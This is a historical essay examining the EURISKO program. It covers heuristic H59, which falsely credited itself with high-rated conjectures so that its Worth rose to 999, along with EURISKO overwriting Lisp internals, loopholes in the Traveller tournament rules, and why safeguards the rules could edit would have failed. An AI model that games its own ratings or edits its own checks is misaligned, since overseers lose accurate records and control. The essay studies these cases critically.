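Lenat does not say what harm H59 did to the program. It may have displaced better heuristics or wasted computer time. The false entries would also have misled any heuristic that looked for patterns in who had discovered what, and finding such patterns was one reason for keeping the records.

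Johnson, who interviewed Lenat about three years after the first tournament, gives a slightly different account. He writes that the heuristic looked for the new concepts with the highest Worth and inserted its name in their MyCreator slots. He adds that it "performed no useful function", which Lenat's paper does not say. The two versions agree on the false claim and its effect but differ over what happened to the real discoverer. Lenat's phrase "one of the discoverers" implies a list on which the other names remained. If MyCreator held only one name, H59 would have had to overwrite it, and the real discoverer would have lost its credit. Lenat's version is more reliable here because he watched the rule at work and published his description first.

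Neither account dates the episode. The heuristics Lenat typed in for the war game, around June 1981, are numbered H61 to H63, so H59 is probably older if the numbers follow the order of creation.

### Where to put a safeguard

Deleting H59 would not have stopped other rules from taking credit in the same way. Lenat writes that this "generic type of finessing" was particularly difficult to prevent, though he does not say whether another rule ever did it.

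In a program built from heuristics, the natural repair would be to add one that looked for false claims of discovery and lowered the Worth of the rules responsible. But other heuristics could have edited it, given it a low rating or deleted it, as they could any other unit. It would also have had to compete for running time with H59, which already had nearly the highest Worth available.

Moving the check into the program's Lisp code would not have been enough either. Lenat had made units for about half of EURISKO's own functions so that the program could monitor and modify itself. He explains that the rules had full access to its code, so they would have had access to any safeguard he wrote there. A rule could have disabled the check by accident while changing a function to make it faster or more general.

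Lenat finally added a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify. He describes it in one sentence, without listing what it contained, explaining how the protection worked or reporting any test of it. The paper is therefore evidence that he needed such a layer, but not of how well it performed.

To stop a rule like H59, the layer had to control which heuristics could write to the list of discoverers, or keep a separate record of which heuristic was running when a conjecture appeared. EURISKO already required some justification whenever a rule stored a value, but the justification concerned the quality of the information behind the value. A number that a rule had calculated quickly, for instance, was less reliable than one it had calculated carefully. Nothing in Lenat's description suggests that the justification determined whether a heuristic was entitled to make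 the entry.

The protected layer was a retreat from the plan to make everything editable, though perhaps little was lost. Lenat had originally represented EURISKO's control structure as units so that the program could improve it, but he admits that its attempts always led to bugs. The units were still useful, since they let EURISKO explain what it was doing and detect when it was in danger of an endless loop. Both abilities require the program to read its own code, but not to change it.

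### The heuristic that deleted itself

After H59, Lenat describes a bug that he considers even stranger. During what he calls a "daring but ill-advised experiment", EURISKO produced a heuristic for eliminating all machine-made heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible. The heuristic was itself machine-made, so it also applied to itself. EURISKO chose it as one of the first to eliminate, which ended the problem.

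The heuristic was partly justified. Lenat says that his early attempts to produce heuristics by machine almost always gave useless results, often worse than useless. But by the time he wrote the paper, EURISKO had also found some good ones, including 11 valuable new heuristics in about 500 hours of work on mathematics. A rule that condemned all machine-made heuristics would have discarded these too.

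Lenat rightly attributes the outcome to luck. If EURISKO had held 21 machine-made heuristics and deleted them in random order, it would have destroyed ten others on average, and all twenty in the worst case, before reaching the one responsible. Nothing in his account suggests that EURISKO detected the danger or that any safeguard was triggered.

This heuristic probably depended on the same kind of record that H59 falsified. It needed to know where each heuristic came from to tell the machine-made ones from those people had typed in, and the MyCreator slot held that information. This is an inference, because Lenat does not give the heuristic's code. If it is right, a false entry in that slot could have affected which heuristics survived.

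### The run that damaged Lisp

EURISKO did its most direct damage while studying Lisp. Lenat had given it units for about 200 common functions of Interlisp, the Lisp dialect he used. These included EQUAL, which tests whether two structures have the same contents, and EQ, a faster test of whether they are the same object in memory. From examples it collected, EURISKO correctly conjectured that EQ was a special case of EQUAL.

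The conjecture was useful at first. One heuristic suggested trying EQ before EQUAL, to save time when both arguments were the same object. EQUAL should already have been fast in that case, but the change did speed it up, which exposed a small bug in Interlisp. EURISKO also had a general heuristic for replacing a function with a faster one that could often do the same job. EURISKO turned this into a rule about using EQ in place of EQUAL where possible, and went through its own code making substitutions. Some were improvements, but Lenat says most of the changes from EQUAL to EQ were "downright bugs".

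EURISKO next defined the set of structures that can be EQUAL without being EQ, and then the set of everything else. The second set was what Lisp programmers call atoms, the indivisible items from which Lisp builds its lists. Once it had this concept, EURISKO began to overwrite the CDR of atoms. For a list, the CDR is everything after the first item. An atom has no remainder, and some Lisp systems of the time used that place in memory for their own information. Lenat does not explain exactly what broke, but he says that EURISKO could now destroy its environment and that this was hard to prevent. He compares the program to humankind, which also discovered atoms and then found that it could destroy its surroundings.

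Lenat does not report that the damage to Lisp earned a high rating, so there is no reason to call it specification gaming or reward tampering. It resembles the H59 case because in both, a rule could write to something the whole program relied on. H59's false entries left EURISKO running with misleading ratings, while a damaged Lisp atom could stop it altogether.

The damage also suggests that a rule might have disabled the protected layer without editing it, by corrupting Lisp itself, if the layer was Lisp code in the same memory as everything else. Lenat does not say whether he added the layer before or after this episode, or whether it covered the underlying language.

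EURISKO did learn something from its mistakes with Lisp. It detected that EQ and NCONC were fast but sometimes gave wrong answers. NCONC joins two lists by altering the first, while the safer APPEND makes a copy. EURISKO then defined a class of functions that were fast but dangerous. As with H12′, these mistakes left evidence that EURISKO could use, whereas H59 filled the record with apparent successes.

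### Whether H59 exploited the rating system

Johnson writes that the heuristic had "in effect" learned how to cheat. The word "exploit" also suggests that the rule found a weakness in the rating system and used it. H59 may equally have been a random variant that the rating system happened to reward.

EURISKO made heuristics by altering other heuristics, and it routinely recorded a heuristic's name on the units that the heuristic created. If an alteration made the name go on any new conjecture with high Worth instead, the result would be H59. Lenat does not say how the rule arose, so this explanation is a guess.

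The rating system would have favored a rule that signed only good conjectures, as H59 did, even if nothing cleverer was involved. That selectivity is still the best evidence for something cleverer, because it looks purposeful. A variant that signed every conjecture would have shared in the failures, and one that signed only poor conjectures would have sunk to the bottom of the ratings, so Lenat would have had no reason to study either. He looked closely at H59 because its Worth was 999, and a rule that signed only good conjectures was the kind most likely to reach that rating.

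Nothing in Lenat's account indicates that EURISKO inferred that a place on the list of discoverers raises a rule's Worth, and then wrote a rule to take advantage. This is conceivable, because the program had an unusual amount of information about itself. It had units for many of its own functions, it could read the Worth of its heuristics, and one of its tasks was to find heuristics that would help it discover more heuristics. But Greiner wrote in March 1981 that users were still making almost all the significant changes to the system, which also makes such an elaborate plan by the program less likely.

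The effect is the same in both cases because the calculation of Worth does not depend on how a name got onto the list. Lenat sees a rating of 999 and wrongly concludes that the program has found something valuable. The repair is also the same, since he has to stop heuristics from writing without restriction to the records that determine their ratings.

A difference might appear only after the repair, when a program that was trying to raise its ratings would look for another way to do it, while random variation would find one only by chance. Even then, the difference could be small because EURISKO ran for so long. In mathematics alone, it considered about a thousand new concepts in 500 hours, and any altered heuristic that happened to gain credit would have had a good chance of surviving.

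EURISKO's own records might have settled the question. Each unit could record what created it, when, and how, and each task came with reasons. For H59, these entries would have shown which heuristic produced it and what the program was working on at the time. Lenat published neither the entries nor H59's code. His Stanford files remained password-protected until after his death, when White_Flame announced in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that they included the program.

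## EURISKO's war-game fleets: evidence from two tournaments

H59's rating came from records that EURISKO kept and could edit. In the Traveller tournaments, other people ran the contest and applied the rules, so the program could do well only by designing fleets that beat its opponents' fleets.

### The contest

Trillion Credit Squadron is part of Traveller, a science-fiction role-playing game from Game Designers' Workshop. Each player spends a budget of a trillion credits on a fleet of warships, and pairs of fleets then fight. The rules contain more than a hundred pages of costs and limits. A player designs ships, trading armour against agility, fuel and weapons, and then combines them into a fleet that must meet further conditions. In *CT Only*, Pete asked other players on a Traveller forum about the tournaments, and one quoted the published conditions for 1981. A fleet could use technology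 up to level 12 and no more than 200 pilots. It had to be able to refuel from a gas giant and make a "jump-3", a journey of a set length between stars.

Players had few decisions to make once a battle began: which ships to put in the front line, which to hold in reserve and which enemy ships to shoot at. Lenat calls most of the battles "tactically trivial" and says the two fleets' designs decided them. This was one reason he thought the game would suit EURISKO.

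Lenat entered the tournaments at Origins, a games convention held over the Fourth of July weekend. The 1981 convention was in San Mateo, California, and the 1982 convention was at the University of Maryland. Each tournament was a six-round knockout. He says the first win made EURISKO the top-ranked player in the United States. Hobby Pages' *Note to Self* (2025), an enthusiast's reconstruction, lists two other national tournaments in 1981, at Gen Con conventions in New Jersey and Wisconsin. Martin Misciagna and Mike Moline won those, and there was no play-off, so calling EURISKO the national champion needs some qualification.

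### How EURISKO searched for a fleet

Lenat added 146 units to EURISKO by hand to describe the game: weapons, kinds of damage, ships, fleets, and the activities of playing a game and running a simulation. He also supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships, each fairly fast and moderately armoured, with one huge gun and some smaller weapons. The game's designers had built a mathematical model of it and concluded that the best possible fleet was about twenty large ships. Most of the human entrants reached much the same conclusion.

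From there, EURISKO repeated a cycle:

1. It altered the fleet, for example by changing the number of ships, their size or their weapons, and threw out any result that broke the rules.
2. It simulated a battle between two fleets, which took between 2 and 30 minutes.
3. It listed the differences between the winner and the loser and framed several general rules, any one of which would have favoured the winning design.
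4. It tested these rules against its records of earlier battles. If more than one survived, it designed new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, and made them fight.
5. It used the surviving rules to guide the next alterations.

Sometimes fleet A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. EURISKO then kept all the rules involved, lowered their Worth a little, and tried a very different fleet.

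The alterations were random at first, but EURISKO soon found that fleets did better with more ships, smaller ships, and more armour. Armour defeated the energy guns, but EURISKO attributed their failure to their inability to fire at long range. It concluded that a weapon useless at one range is probably not worth buying in quantity, which Lenat considered good advice despite the faulty reasoning.

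The most general lesson was that the best choice in this game is nearly always near an extreme but not at it. The final fleet had 96 ships, and the limit was 100. Most ships had an agility of 2, just above the minimum, and one weapon of each small type rather than none or many.

By the time Lenat wrote his paper, the search had used 1,300 hours of processor time on Xerox 1100 workstations. Johnson puts the number of simulated battles before the first tournament at about 10,000. Together, these figures give an average of just under eight minutes a battle, which is within Lenat's range, although his hours may include work for the 1982 tournament. Either way, the first search was short, since the energy-gun unit dates from only a month before the tournament.

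During that month, Lenat himself weeded out some of EURISKO's heuristics and rewarded others after each night's run, or about every 12 hours of machine time.

### The 1981 fleet and why it won

The organisers' magazine printed the winning fleet, and players later copied the listing into *HG Starships* (Munn, Clark and colleagues), a collection of mailing-list messages from 1995. Hobby Pages adds notes on what most of the ships were for.

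| Class | Ships | Tons each | Probable purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | 75 | 11,100 | Armoured missile ship for the front line |
| Garter | 4 | 12,000 | Tender for other ships |
| Cisor | 4 | 19,980 | Carries one of the fleet's few big guns |
| Queller | 3 | 19,600 | Destroys enemy lifeboats |
| Wasp | 7 | 1,000 | Lifeboat, very hard to hit |
| Bee | 3 | 99 | Unclear |

Most of the hulls were hollowed-out asteroids, which were cheap. The typical opponent had about 20 ships, each with one enormous gun, many laser-type weapons, fairly high agility and little armour. Lenat gives the course of a battle between two such fleets:

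| Stage | Opponent's ships | EURISKO's ships |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 96 |
| After the first exchange of fire | 15 | 81 |
| After the second | 11 | 70 |
| After the fourth | 1 | 46 |
| After the fifth | 0 | Not given |

In the first exchange EURISKO lost 15 ships and sank 5, but its losses were 16 per cent of its fleet, while the opponent's were 25 per cent. The opponent therefore lost firepower faster, and the gap widened with each exchange.

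Pete explains the win by Lanchester's law, a simple model of attrition. Suppose one side has A ships that each sink *a* enemy ships per exchange, and the other has B ships that each sink *b*. The first side wins if *a*A² is greater than *b*B². Fleet size is squared because a larger fleet both fires more shots and takes longer to destroy. The first exchange gives *a* = 5/96 for EURISKO and *b* = 15/20 for its opponent, so EURISKO's strength was 480 and the opponent's was 300. Each of the opponent's ships was about 14 times as deadly as one of EURISKO's, but with 4.8 times as many ships, EURISKO could have won against ships up to 23 times as deadly as its own.

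The law predicts that about 59 of EURISKO's ships would survive, more than Lenat reports. Damage from earlier exchanges may explain the difference. Between the second and fourth exchanges, at most 11 enemy ships sank 24 of EURISKO's in two rounds of fire, so some must have sunk more than one in a single round, perhaps because their targets were already crippled.

Lenat describes this as the most common course of EURISKO's battles, but only his first opponent can have fought to the end. The second did some calculations and resigned without firing a shot. Later opponents gave up during the first or second round of combat, except the last, who surrendered before the final began. A typical battle in the tournament took two to four hours, while most of EURISKO's took a few minutes.

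### The loopholes

The fleet's numbers and armour made sense under the game's rules as a whole, but some of its other advantages depended on individual rules that worked in ways their designers had not intended.

Under one such rule, each crew hit reduced the number of people on board to the largest power of ten below the current number, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board. The first crew hit left 100 people, enough to run the ship, whereas a crew of 99 would have fallen to 10. The trick worked only once per ship, since a second hit would reduce the crew to 10.

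Lenat does not say which fleet used this trick. In the 1981 listing, the Eurisko class has a crew of 131 and no other class has a listed crew of 101, though the entry for the Cisor class is blank. EURISKO may have used the trick in 1982, or in designs that never reached a tournament.

Lenat says that most of the ships also carried a single laser to absorb damage. In *HG Starships*, Kenneth Hagler and Hans Rancke explain how this could work. When a ship had only one battery of some weapon, each hit reduced that battery's strength by one point instead of destroying it, and the defender chose which weapon took the hit. The Eurisko class had one laser battery of strength 3 and one energy battery of strength 4. On this reading, those two batteries could take seven hits before the ship lost any of the missiles it fought with.

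EURISKO found the lifeboat by accident in its simulations, when a tiny, very agile ship was the only survivor of an otherwise awful fleet. The enemy could not hit it however many rounds the battle lasted. EURISKO turned this into a rule that every fleet should include such a ship. Another, very general rule then led it to search for something that could destroy one. The result was the Queller, which had the largest possible guidance computer and a single giant accelerator, an easily aimed weapon that most players ignored because it could not hurt armoured ships.

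Neither kind of ship had to fight in the tournament. In the final, Lenat's opponent also had a fleet of heavily armoured ships with few large weapons, but he had no lifeboat and nothing that could kill one. Lenat told him that if EURISKO's fleet began to lose, it would leave only the lifeboat in the front line, withdraw and repair the other ships, and start the battle again. It could repeat this until it was ahead and then fight to the end. The opponent worked through the figures and surrendered.

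Some players doubt that the plan would have worked. A contributor to another forum thread, *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!*, argues that every ship in EURISKO's own fleet could hit the Wasp, as could any big gun or moderately strong missile battery. Lenat describes the lifeboat as unarmoured and purely defensive, but the Wasp's design code in the listing gives it a missile battery and as much armour as the Eurisko class. The lifeboat in the simulations may have been an earlier design. The final opponent's surrender is evidence that he believed the threat, but not that the plan would have worked.

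Players have argued most about drop tanks, external fuel tanks that a ship can jettison. Hagler noticed that none of the ships could jump without them, so an enemy could have shot the tanks off, withdrawn, and waited a month for the fleet to run out of fuel. This weakness did not matter in a one-off battle. One player in *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!* complained that the organisers should have disqualified the fleet, and another replied that the rules allowed drop tanks until 1983. Lenat's paper supports the reply, because it lists the removal of drop tanks among the changes planned for 1983.

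The drop tanks may have been Lenat's idea. A player in the thread Pete started suspected this, and none of the 146 units Lenat lists is named after them. This is weak evidence, since a unit with a different name could have held the information.

Lenat was not surprised that EURISKO had found loopholes rather than naval insight. The other players applied rules of thumb from real warfare, so they built reasonable fleets, the kind the game's designers anticipated. EURISKO had no common sense to keep it from building strange ones.

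### New rules and a second win

After the 1981 season, the organisers set out to fix the game. Housman (1982) drafted a list of changes in *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*. He began by noting that, contrary to expectations, the shiny wedge-shaped ships had lost to "the Rocks", and the best weapon was the nuclear missile. Housman ran tournament play himself, so his draft is the closest thing to an organiser's account of what had gone wrong.

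| Problem in 1981 | Housman's proposal |
|---|---|
| Some small ships are impossible to hit | A roll of 12 always hits a fighter |
| Fleets repair themselves too quickly | No repairs in tournament play |
| Players buy single batteries only to absorb hits | One hit destroys a battery of small weapons, except on very small ships |
| Missiles weigh nothing and never run out | Limited ammunition, with weight |
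| Some games never end | A time limit, with the winner decided by the value of the losses |

The first three proposals would have removed advantages that Lenat describes. He confirms that the organisers banned repairs, and says they changed the rules to eliminate what EURISKO had found. But Housman never mentions Lenat or the program, and his complaints go beyond EURISKO's fleet. He reports games that ran for 550 rounds without a result, which cannot have been EURISKO's, and writes that "designers" in general were buying batteries to absorb hits. Other players may have copied the published fleet by then, or found the same loophole without a computer.

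The draft survives among the Stanford files that White_Flame announced after Lenat's death. It is dated 4 February 1982 and includes comments from two people identified only by their initials. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers released the final rules only a week or so before the tournament. Both dates can be right, but the draft suggests that he could have known five months earlier which changes were likely.

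Lenat says that the new rules made many of EURISKO's designs illegal or useless but left most of its general heuristics valid. The heuristic about nearly extreme solutions quickly led EURISKO to a ship with practically no defence, which filled a key role in the new fleet. Most of the 1982 ships were very fast and had no armour, the opposite of the year before. They still had no large weapons, although the rule changes had made these much cheaper. Experienced players jeered at this fleet as they had at the first, and again the last opponent resigned without firing a shot. Lenat credits the offensive ships but does not explain what they threatened to do.

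Neither Pete nor Hobby Pages could find a listing of the 1982 fleet, so that year's win is much harder to examine. According to a popular story, the fleet destroyed its own damaged ships to keep up its speed. Neither Lenat's paper nor Johnson's article mentions this, but Housman's draft shows how it could have happened. The draft would have let players abandon damaged ships, and one of the comments proposes calculating a fleet's agility only from the ships still in its lines. Under those rules, abandoning the slowest ships could have made the fleet faster, but the draft would also have counted their full value as a loss.

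### Why Lenat stopped

Lenat did not compete in 1983. Johnson quotes him as saying that the organisers were "very unhappy" about the second win, "basically asked us not to compete again", and said they would end the tournaments if he entered and won. Lenat did not want the tournaments to end.

The request is plausible, but the only evidence for it comes from Lenat. Hobby Pages repeats the story without naming an organiser who confirmed it. In the paper, which he revised in October 1982, three months after the second win, Lenat describes the new rules for 1983 and looks forward to "the new challenge". The organisers may have made the request after that. If they had already made it, he left it out of the paper and still expected to enter.

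### The program's share of the credit

Lenat divided the credit 60/40 but added that neither he nor EURISKO could have won alone. He credited the program with all the innovative designs and with recognising the importance of most of them. He said that he recognised the rest himself and caught errors that EURISKO would have taken far too long to correct. He also chose the starting fleet and wrote the 146 units, and EURISKO would have had nothing to search without them.

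The 60/40 split is Lenat's impression, not a measurement. A commenter on *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, a LessWrong post, suspects that even 40 per cent overstates the program's share, because Lenat was trying to promote his software. Lenat might also have unintentionally underrated his own daily choices, since a heuristic he kept looks afterwards like something the program found unaided.

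The fleet won under the organisers' rules, against opponents who wanted to beat it, so its main strengths were in the real game and did not depend on a mistake in Lenat's simulator. Lenat could not have established this at Stanford. He told Johnson that he had never played the game before the first tournament and did not think he had even watched anyone play it. If his simulator had contained a mistake, EURISKO could have spent the month exploiting it, much as Feldt's aircraft brakes exploited an overflowing number.

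None of those witnesses could see how the fleet was designed. Mark Clark, who had a copy of the organisers' magazine in 1995, reported in *HG Starships* that the magazine called the entry the "most unique" fleet and did not mention a computer. The magazine is good evidence for the fleet's design and its win, but it provides no evidence about EURISKO.

By Lenat's account, the runner-up in 1981 had a similar but less extreme fleet, and nothing suggests that he used a program like EURISKO. According to Hobby Pages, he too would have beaten all the conventional fleets. A person could therefore probably reach the main idea, many small armoured ships, without EURISKO's help. The lifeboat and its killer are more likely to be the program's own contribution, because Lenat found no other entrant who had brought anything like them.

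A fairer test would have been to run the search for the same number of hours without the morning inspections and enter both fleets, but Lenat reports no such run.

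## Surviving code and critics: how far the reports can be checked

Lenat never published EURISKO's code, so other researchers could not repeat the fleet search or look for H59. He had been more open about AM. In his thesis he named the Stanford directory that held the program and wrote, "if you want to steal AM, take all four files!" When people asked for either program in later decades, he said he had kept no copy. White_Flame, the programmer who eventually found the files, says the papers avoided technical detail.

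With more users, there would have been more people who could report what EURISKO did. Greiner hoped in 1981 for a network of people who would each add a body of knowledge to the program, but two years later Lenat still wrote of new users adding rules as something for the future. Programmers who wanted to rebuild EURISKO complained that they could not work out its main loop from the papers. Some wondered whether the program was like Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's movements. Lenat's secrecy left readers unable to tell what the program had found from what he had supplied or read into its output, though it does not show that his results were false.

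Other people wrote their own versions of AM, including one in Prolog. These versions can show that the published ideas work, but not that Lenat's program did what he reported.

### The critique of AM and the reply

The most detailed published criticism concerned AM. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, argued that much AI research consisted of large, impressive-looking programs whose theoretical content was not always clear, so other researchers had no stable base to build on. They used AM as their example because it performed well but its techniques were obscure. In their introduction, which Cambridge University Press later put online as part of a book, *AM* (2010), they connect the problem with the youth of the field and its lack of a settled way of doing research.

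Lenat had described AM as hundreds of separate concepts and rules controlled by a very simple loop, which took the top task from the agenda and tried to carry it out. Ritchie and Hanna found signs that the program was less tidy. Some rules were mixed in with the control logic, and others had conditions that depended on what AM had already tried, which the published scheme did not allow.

Many of the published rules were also too vague to program from. One applied when two expressions were "structurally similar" and another replaced a value with a "very similar" one, but Lenat defined neither phrase. Much of the discovery may therefore have depended on the procedures that decided what counted as similar. The user could help too, because one rule raised the priority of any task involving a concept the user had recently mentioned.

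Lenat accepted much of this. He conceded that AM's 243 published rules were only about 150 pieces of code, because he had often combined several rules into one piece. (Greiner's overview gives a third figure, 350.) He maintained that the main loop was as simple as he had said and that the complications were all in the rules. He also argued that his descriptions could not have been too sloppy, because his critics had correctly guessed how several unclear parts worked. This is a weak defence, because someone rebuilding AM without Lenat's help could not have known whether a guess was right.

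In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown (1983) took up the larger question of why the programs seemed to succeed. A longer version of their paper appeared directly after the critique in the same journal issue. AM altered short Lisp programs, and people read the results as mathematics. For example, a program that checks whether two lists have the same length can represent numerical equality, and one that returns a list whose length is the product of two other lists' lengths can represent multiplication.

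Lenat and Brown conceded that any system that generated enough short Lisp programs would produce some that an observer could read as concepts as sophisticated as AM's. They found this interesting, and suggested looking for other languages in which short random strings are likely to be useful. The concession makes AM weaker evidence for the power of heuristics, because if random changes to Lisp programs often look like mathematics, AM might have found many of the same concepts with poorer heuristics or none. Running AM with the heuristics switched off would have measured how much they contributed.

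Lenat himself raised a related worry, that AM's seemingly general heuristics might be known mathematics in disguise. He did not believe this, but he treated EURISKO as a test because it had to use the same methods in several fields and find at least a few things that were new to everyone.

### Which objections apply to EURISKO

EURISKO's labelled slots partly answered the complaint about untidy code, because anyone who had the program could list the parts of a heuristic. But readers of the papers had neither H59's code nor the formula for Worth.

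Human help is at least as serious a problem in EURISKO as it was in AM. A user could point to a topic with a cursor, and EURISKO then gave it much more weight than the others. Lenat also "hand-smoothed" most of the concepts it found in number theory, for instance by replacing a valid but slow factoring method with a faster one. In the fleet search, he removed and rewarded heuristics himself.

Greiner's overview shows how hard it was to tell what EURISKO could already do from what was only planned. Much of it is an invented conversation in which a user teaches EURISKO to design circuits. Greiner labels the scenario imaginary and asks sceptics to bear with its "outlandish seeming claims", but he describes many of the program's abilities in the present tense.

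These objections weaken the report of H59 less than the reports of EURISKO's discoveries. A critic can argue that a mathematical concept existed only in an observer's reading of the code, or that Lenat steered the program towards it. Neither argument explains away a rule that put its own name in a list of discoverers, and Lenat had no obvious reason to steer EURISKO towards that. But it made a good story, and he may have simplified it when he told it.

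### The files in the Stanford archive

In November 2023, a few months after Lenat died, White_Flame joked in an online chat about the invitation to steal AM. "AM" is useless as a search term, so White_Flame searched for the filenames in the thesis and found the files in SAILDART, Bruce Baumgart's archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory. The rest of Lenat's files from his Stanford years were there too.

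The AM files may not all belong to the same version of the program. According to white-flame, in *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*, one file is much newer than the others, and a working copy might need an older version of it from the archive. Someone also split another file in two after Lenat wrote the thesis. Even if these files ran successfully, the program might not be the one that Ritchie and Hanna criticised.

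The programmer White_Flame thought at first that EURISKO's source "might be complete". Another programmer, seveno4, then ran it "with almost no changes" in Medley, a revived version of the Interlisp system. seveno4's repository has instructions for compiling, loading and running the code.

This is good evidence that EURISKO was a real program and that much of it survives, but it does not settle whether the program behaved as Lenat reported. In their announcement and instructions, respectively, White_Flame and seveno4 describe no discoveries from the new runs and no heuristic that took credit for another's work. They also do not say whether the runnable version contains H59, the protected layer or the 146 Traveller units. White_Flame found Traveller files mixed in with the EURISKO files in the archive, but does not report a new fleet search.

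### A log from March 1981

Lenat's files also include records of EURISKO at work, among them the log of a run he started at 1:30 a.m. on 20 March (Lenat 1981). The log is his own file, so it is not independent evidence, but it is a working record that he left unpublished, and it shows parts of the program that his papers describe only in English.

Many tasks in the log just turn EURISKO's attention to a concept, and these name no heuristic to credit. A task to do something specific, such as finding examples, carries the name of the heuristic that deserves credit for it. The second task of the run had these parts:

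| Part of the task | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rating | 825 |
| Concept | Perfect squares |
| Slot to fill | Examples |
| Reason | To study perfect squares, EURISKO must gather data about them |
| Credit to | H7 |

This task stalled because EURISKO had no recorded results from squaring numbers. The next task, credited to H10, collected 200 of them. EURISKO then went back to perfect squares in a task again credited to H7.

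Some tasks in the log are credited to two heuristics, such as H5 and H1. This supports Lenat's description, in which H59 added itself to a list of discoverers. It is harder to reconcile with Johnson's version, in which H59 put its name in a slot for a unit's creator, if that slot held only one name. The log's credits are for tasks, however, while H59 claimed credit for conjectures, so the match is not exact.

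After 118 tasks, the user, presumably Lenat, interrupted the run and opened a heuristic called H2 in an editor. H2 was meant to "kill a concept that leads to lots of garbage". When a task had created new units, H2 looked up their credited creators and searched for any whose products had all gone unused. If such a creator's Worth was 175 or less, H2 ran a set of "hindsight" rules on it and then deleted it. This fits Lenat's account of H12′, the faulty heuristic whose deletion led EURISKO to write rules against the same mistake.

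H2 also shows that EURISKO could use the credit records to penalize a heuristic. This would not have stopped H59, because H2 penalized a creator only if none of its products had been useful, and H59 listed itself as a creator only of highly rated conjectures.

The log also shows EURISKO making altered copies of a heuristic, H1, whose code contained H1's own name. H1 was a rule to look for narrower versions of actions that were sometimes valuable but usually poor. One of its slots held the code that added such a task to the agenda and credited H1. EURISKO randomly chose this slot to change in a copy of H1. The new code, as printed in the log, looks for a different kind of variant but still credits H1. If the copy ever ran in that form, H1 would have received credit for tasks the copy added to the agenda.

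Another random edit changed how a copy of H1 rated its conjectures. The original code worked like this:

The Worth of the conjecture is the average of two numbers. The first is how close the share of good results is to 0.1, and the second is the average Worth of H1 and the action it concerns.

In the copy, EURISKO replaced H1's name in this formula with H1-2, the name of an earlier copy. The copy would therefore have rated its conjectures partly by another heuristic's Worth. The formula also made ratings partly circular. If both averages are ordinary means, raising H1's Worth by 200 would raise the rating of each of its conjectures by 50, even if the conjectures were no better.

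These edits are the best surviving evidence that H59 may have been a lucky variant. Heuristics carried names in their code, the names controlled credit and ratings, and EURISKO altered that code at random. It could even alter a rating directly, as when it chose the Worth slot of a concept called Abbrev and made one copy with a Worth of 26 instead of 300. The edits don't show that H59 arose in the same way, but EURISKO would not have had to do anything unusual to produce it like this.

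H59 does not appear in these 118 tasks. The numbered heuristics that EURISKO examined run only from H1 to H12. If those were all it had, H59 may date from the spring of 1981, between this run and the Traveller rules numbered H61 to H63. But Lenat might have loaded only part of his collection. The name is also hard to explain, because EURISKO called its copies of H1 "H1-1", "H1-2" and so on, whereas H59 looks like the name of a rule that a person typed in. Lenat may have renamed it, or EURISKO may have used different names in another version or for rules it did not copy from existing ones.

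### What a rerun would need

If someone ran EURISKO in Medley and it did not produce another H59, that would be only weak evidence that the first one never existed. The program makes random choices, so it might take a different path each time. Lenat also edited its rules between runs, and during them if he was the user in the March log, and no one can reproduce those edits from the source alone. If the surviving version already includes the protected layer, that layer may block the behaviour altogether.

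Writing H59 by hand from Lenat's description, adding it to the running program and recording its Worth would be easier. If its Worth climbed towards 999, this would confirm that the program rewarded false credit, though not that EURISKO invented the rule. If its Worth did not change, someone would have to check whether this version had the same credit system and whether anything was protecting the records. Searching every saved file for the name H59 would be quicker still, and might find the original rule with its date and creator.

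Murphy's case is much easier to check. He released the source code and videos of the runs, so anyone can watch the pause and inspect the search that produced it. Playfun selected which futures to keep without human input, so a new run does not depend on repeating anyone's judgement. A new run requires the game, a recording of human play and a good deal of computing time.

The surviving code makes it possible to rerun the Tetris experiment, but it is unclear whether anyone has done so with new random choices or, if they did, whether the program paused again.

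| Claim | Best support | Independently reproduced? |
|---|---|---|
| Playfun paused Tetris before it would have lost | Murphy's report, code and video | No confirmed repeat |
| EURISKO existed as a working program | Recovered code | Yes, it runs in Medley |
| EURISKO recorded credit and edited its own heuristics | Log from March 1981 | No results reported from new runs |
| H59 took credit and reached a Worth of 999 | Lenat's report only | No confirmed repeat |
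| A protected layer prevented this kind of cheating | Lenat's report only | No confirmed test |
| EURISKO found the main ideas for the winning fleets | Lenat's report; Traveller files survive | No rerun of EURISKO's search reported |

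## How such cases were collected and retold

Readers usually encounter H59 and the Tetris pause in a sentence or two of someone else's argument about intelligent machines. Over forty years, those arguments shifted from the promise of self-improving programs to the danger of machines that tamper with their own rewards. The retellings also changed some of the facts, mostly in small ways.

### EURISKO as a success

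Writers in the 1980s mainly admired EURISKO. Forsyth (1984), in *The Expert Systems Phenomenon*, praised its notation for rules and concepts, which he thought expressive enough to allow "a rudimentary self-consciousness". In his example, EURISKO found that rules written by people tended to be better than its own, made a rule to delete every machine-made rule, and luckily deleted that rule first.

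Lenat wrote that the heuristic was "one of the first" to be eliminated, so others may have preceded it. Forsyth also gives a reason for the rule, but Lenat mentions only an ill-advised experiment and no comparison with human rules.

The episode is poor evidence of self-consciousness. A clean-up script that deletes every file in a folder will delete itself if someone has saved it there, but nobody would call the script self-conscious. Forsyth saw self-consciousness in EURISKO's "meta-rules" (rules about rules), but Lenat had deliberately avoided making them a separate class. EURISKO later drew the distinction itself. Lenat says it did so mainly for aesthetic reasons, and kept the distinction because these rules took much longer to run on other rules than on ordinary concepts.

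Johnson called EURISKO a computer "with a mind of its own" in his title, but he introduced H59 as a bug. He described it alongside another kind of faulty heuristic, which did little more than trigger itself repeatedly, trapping the program in an endless loop. The comparison makes H59 look like ordinary trouble with an experimental program. His closing remark, that the rule had in effect learned how to cheat, is closer to how later writers understood it.

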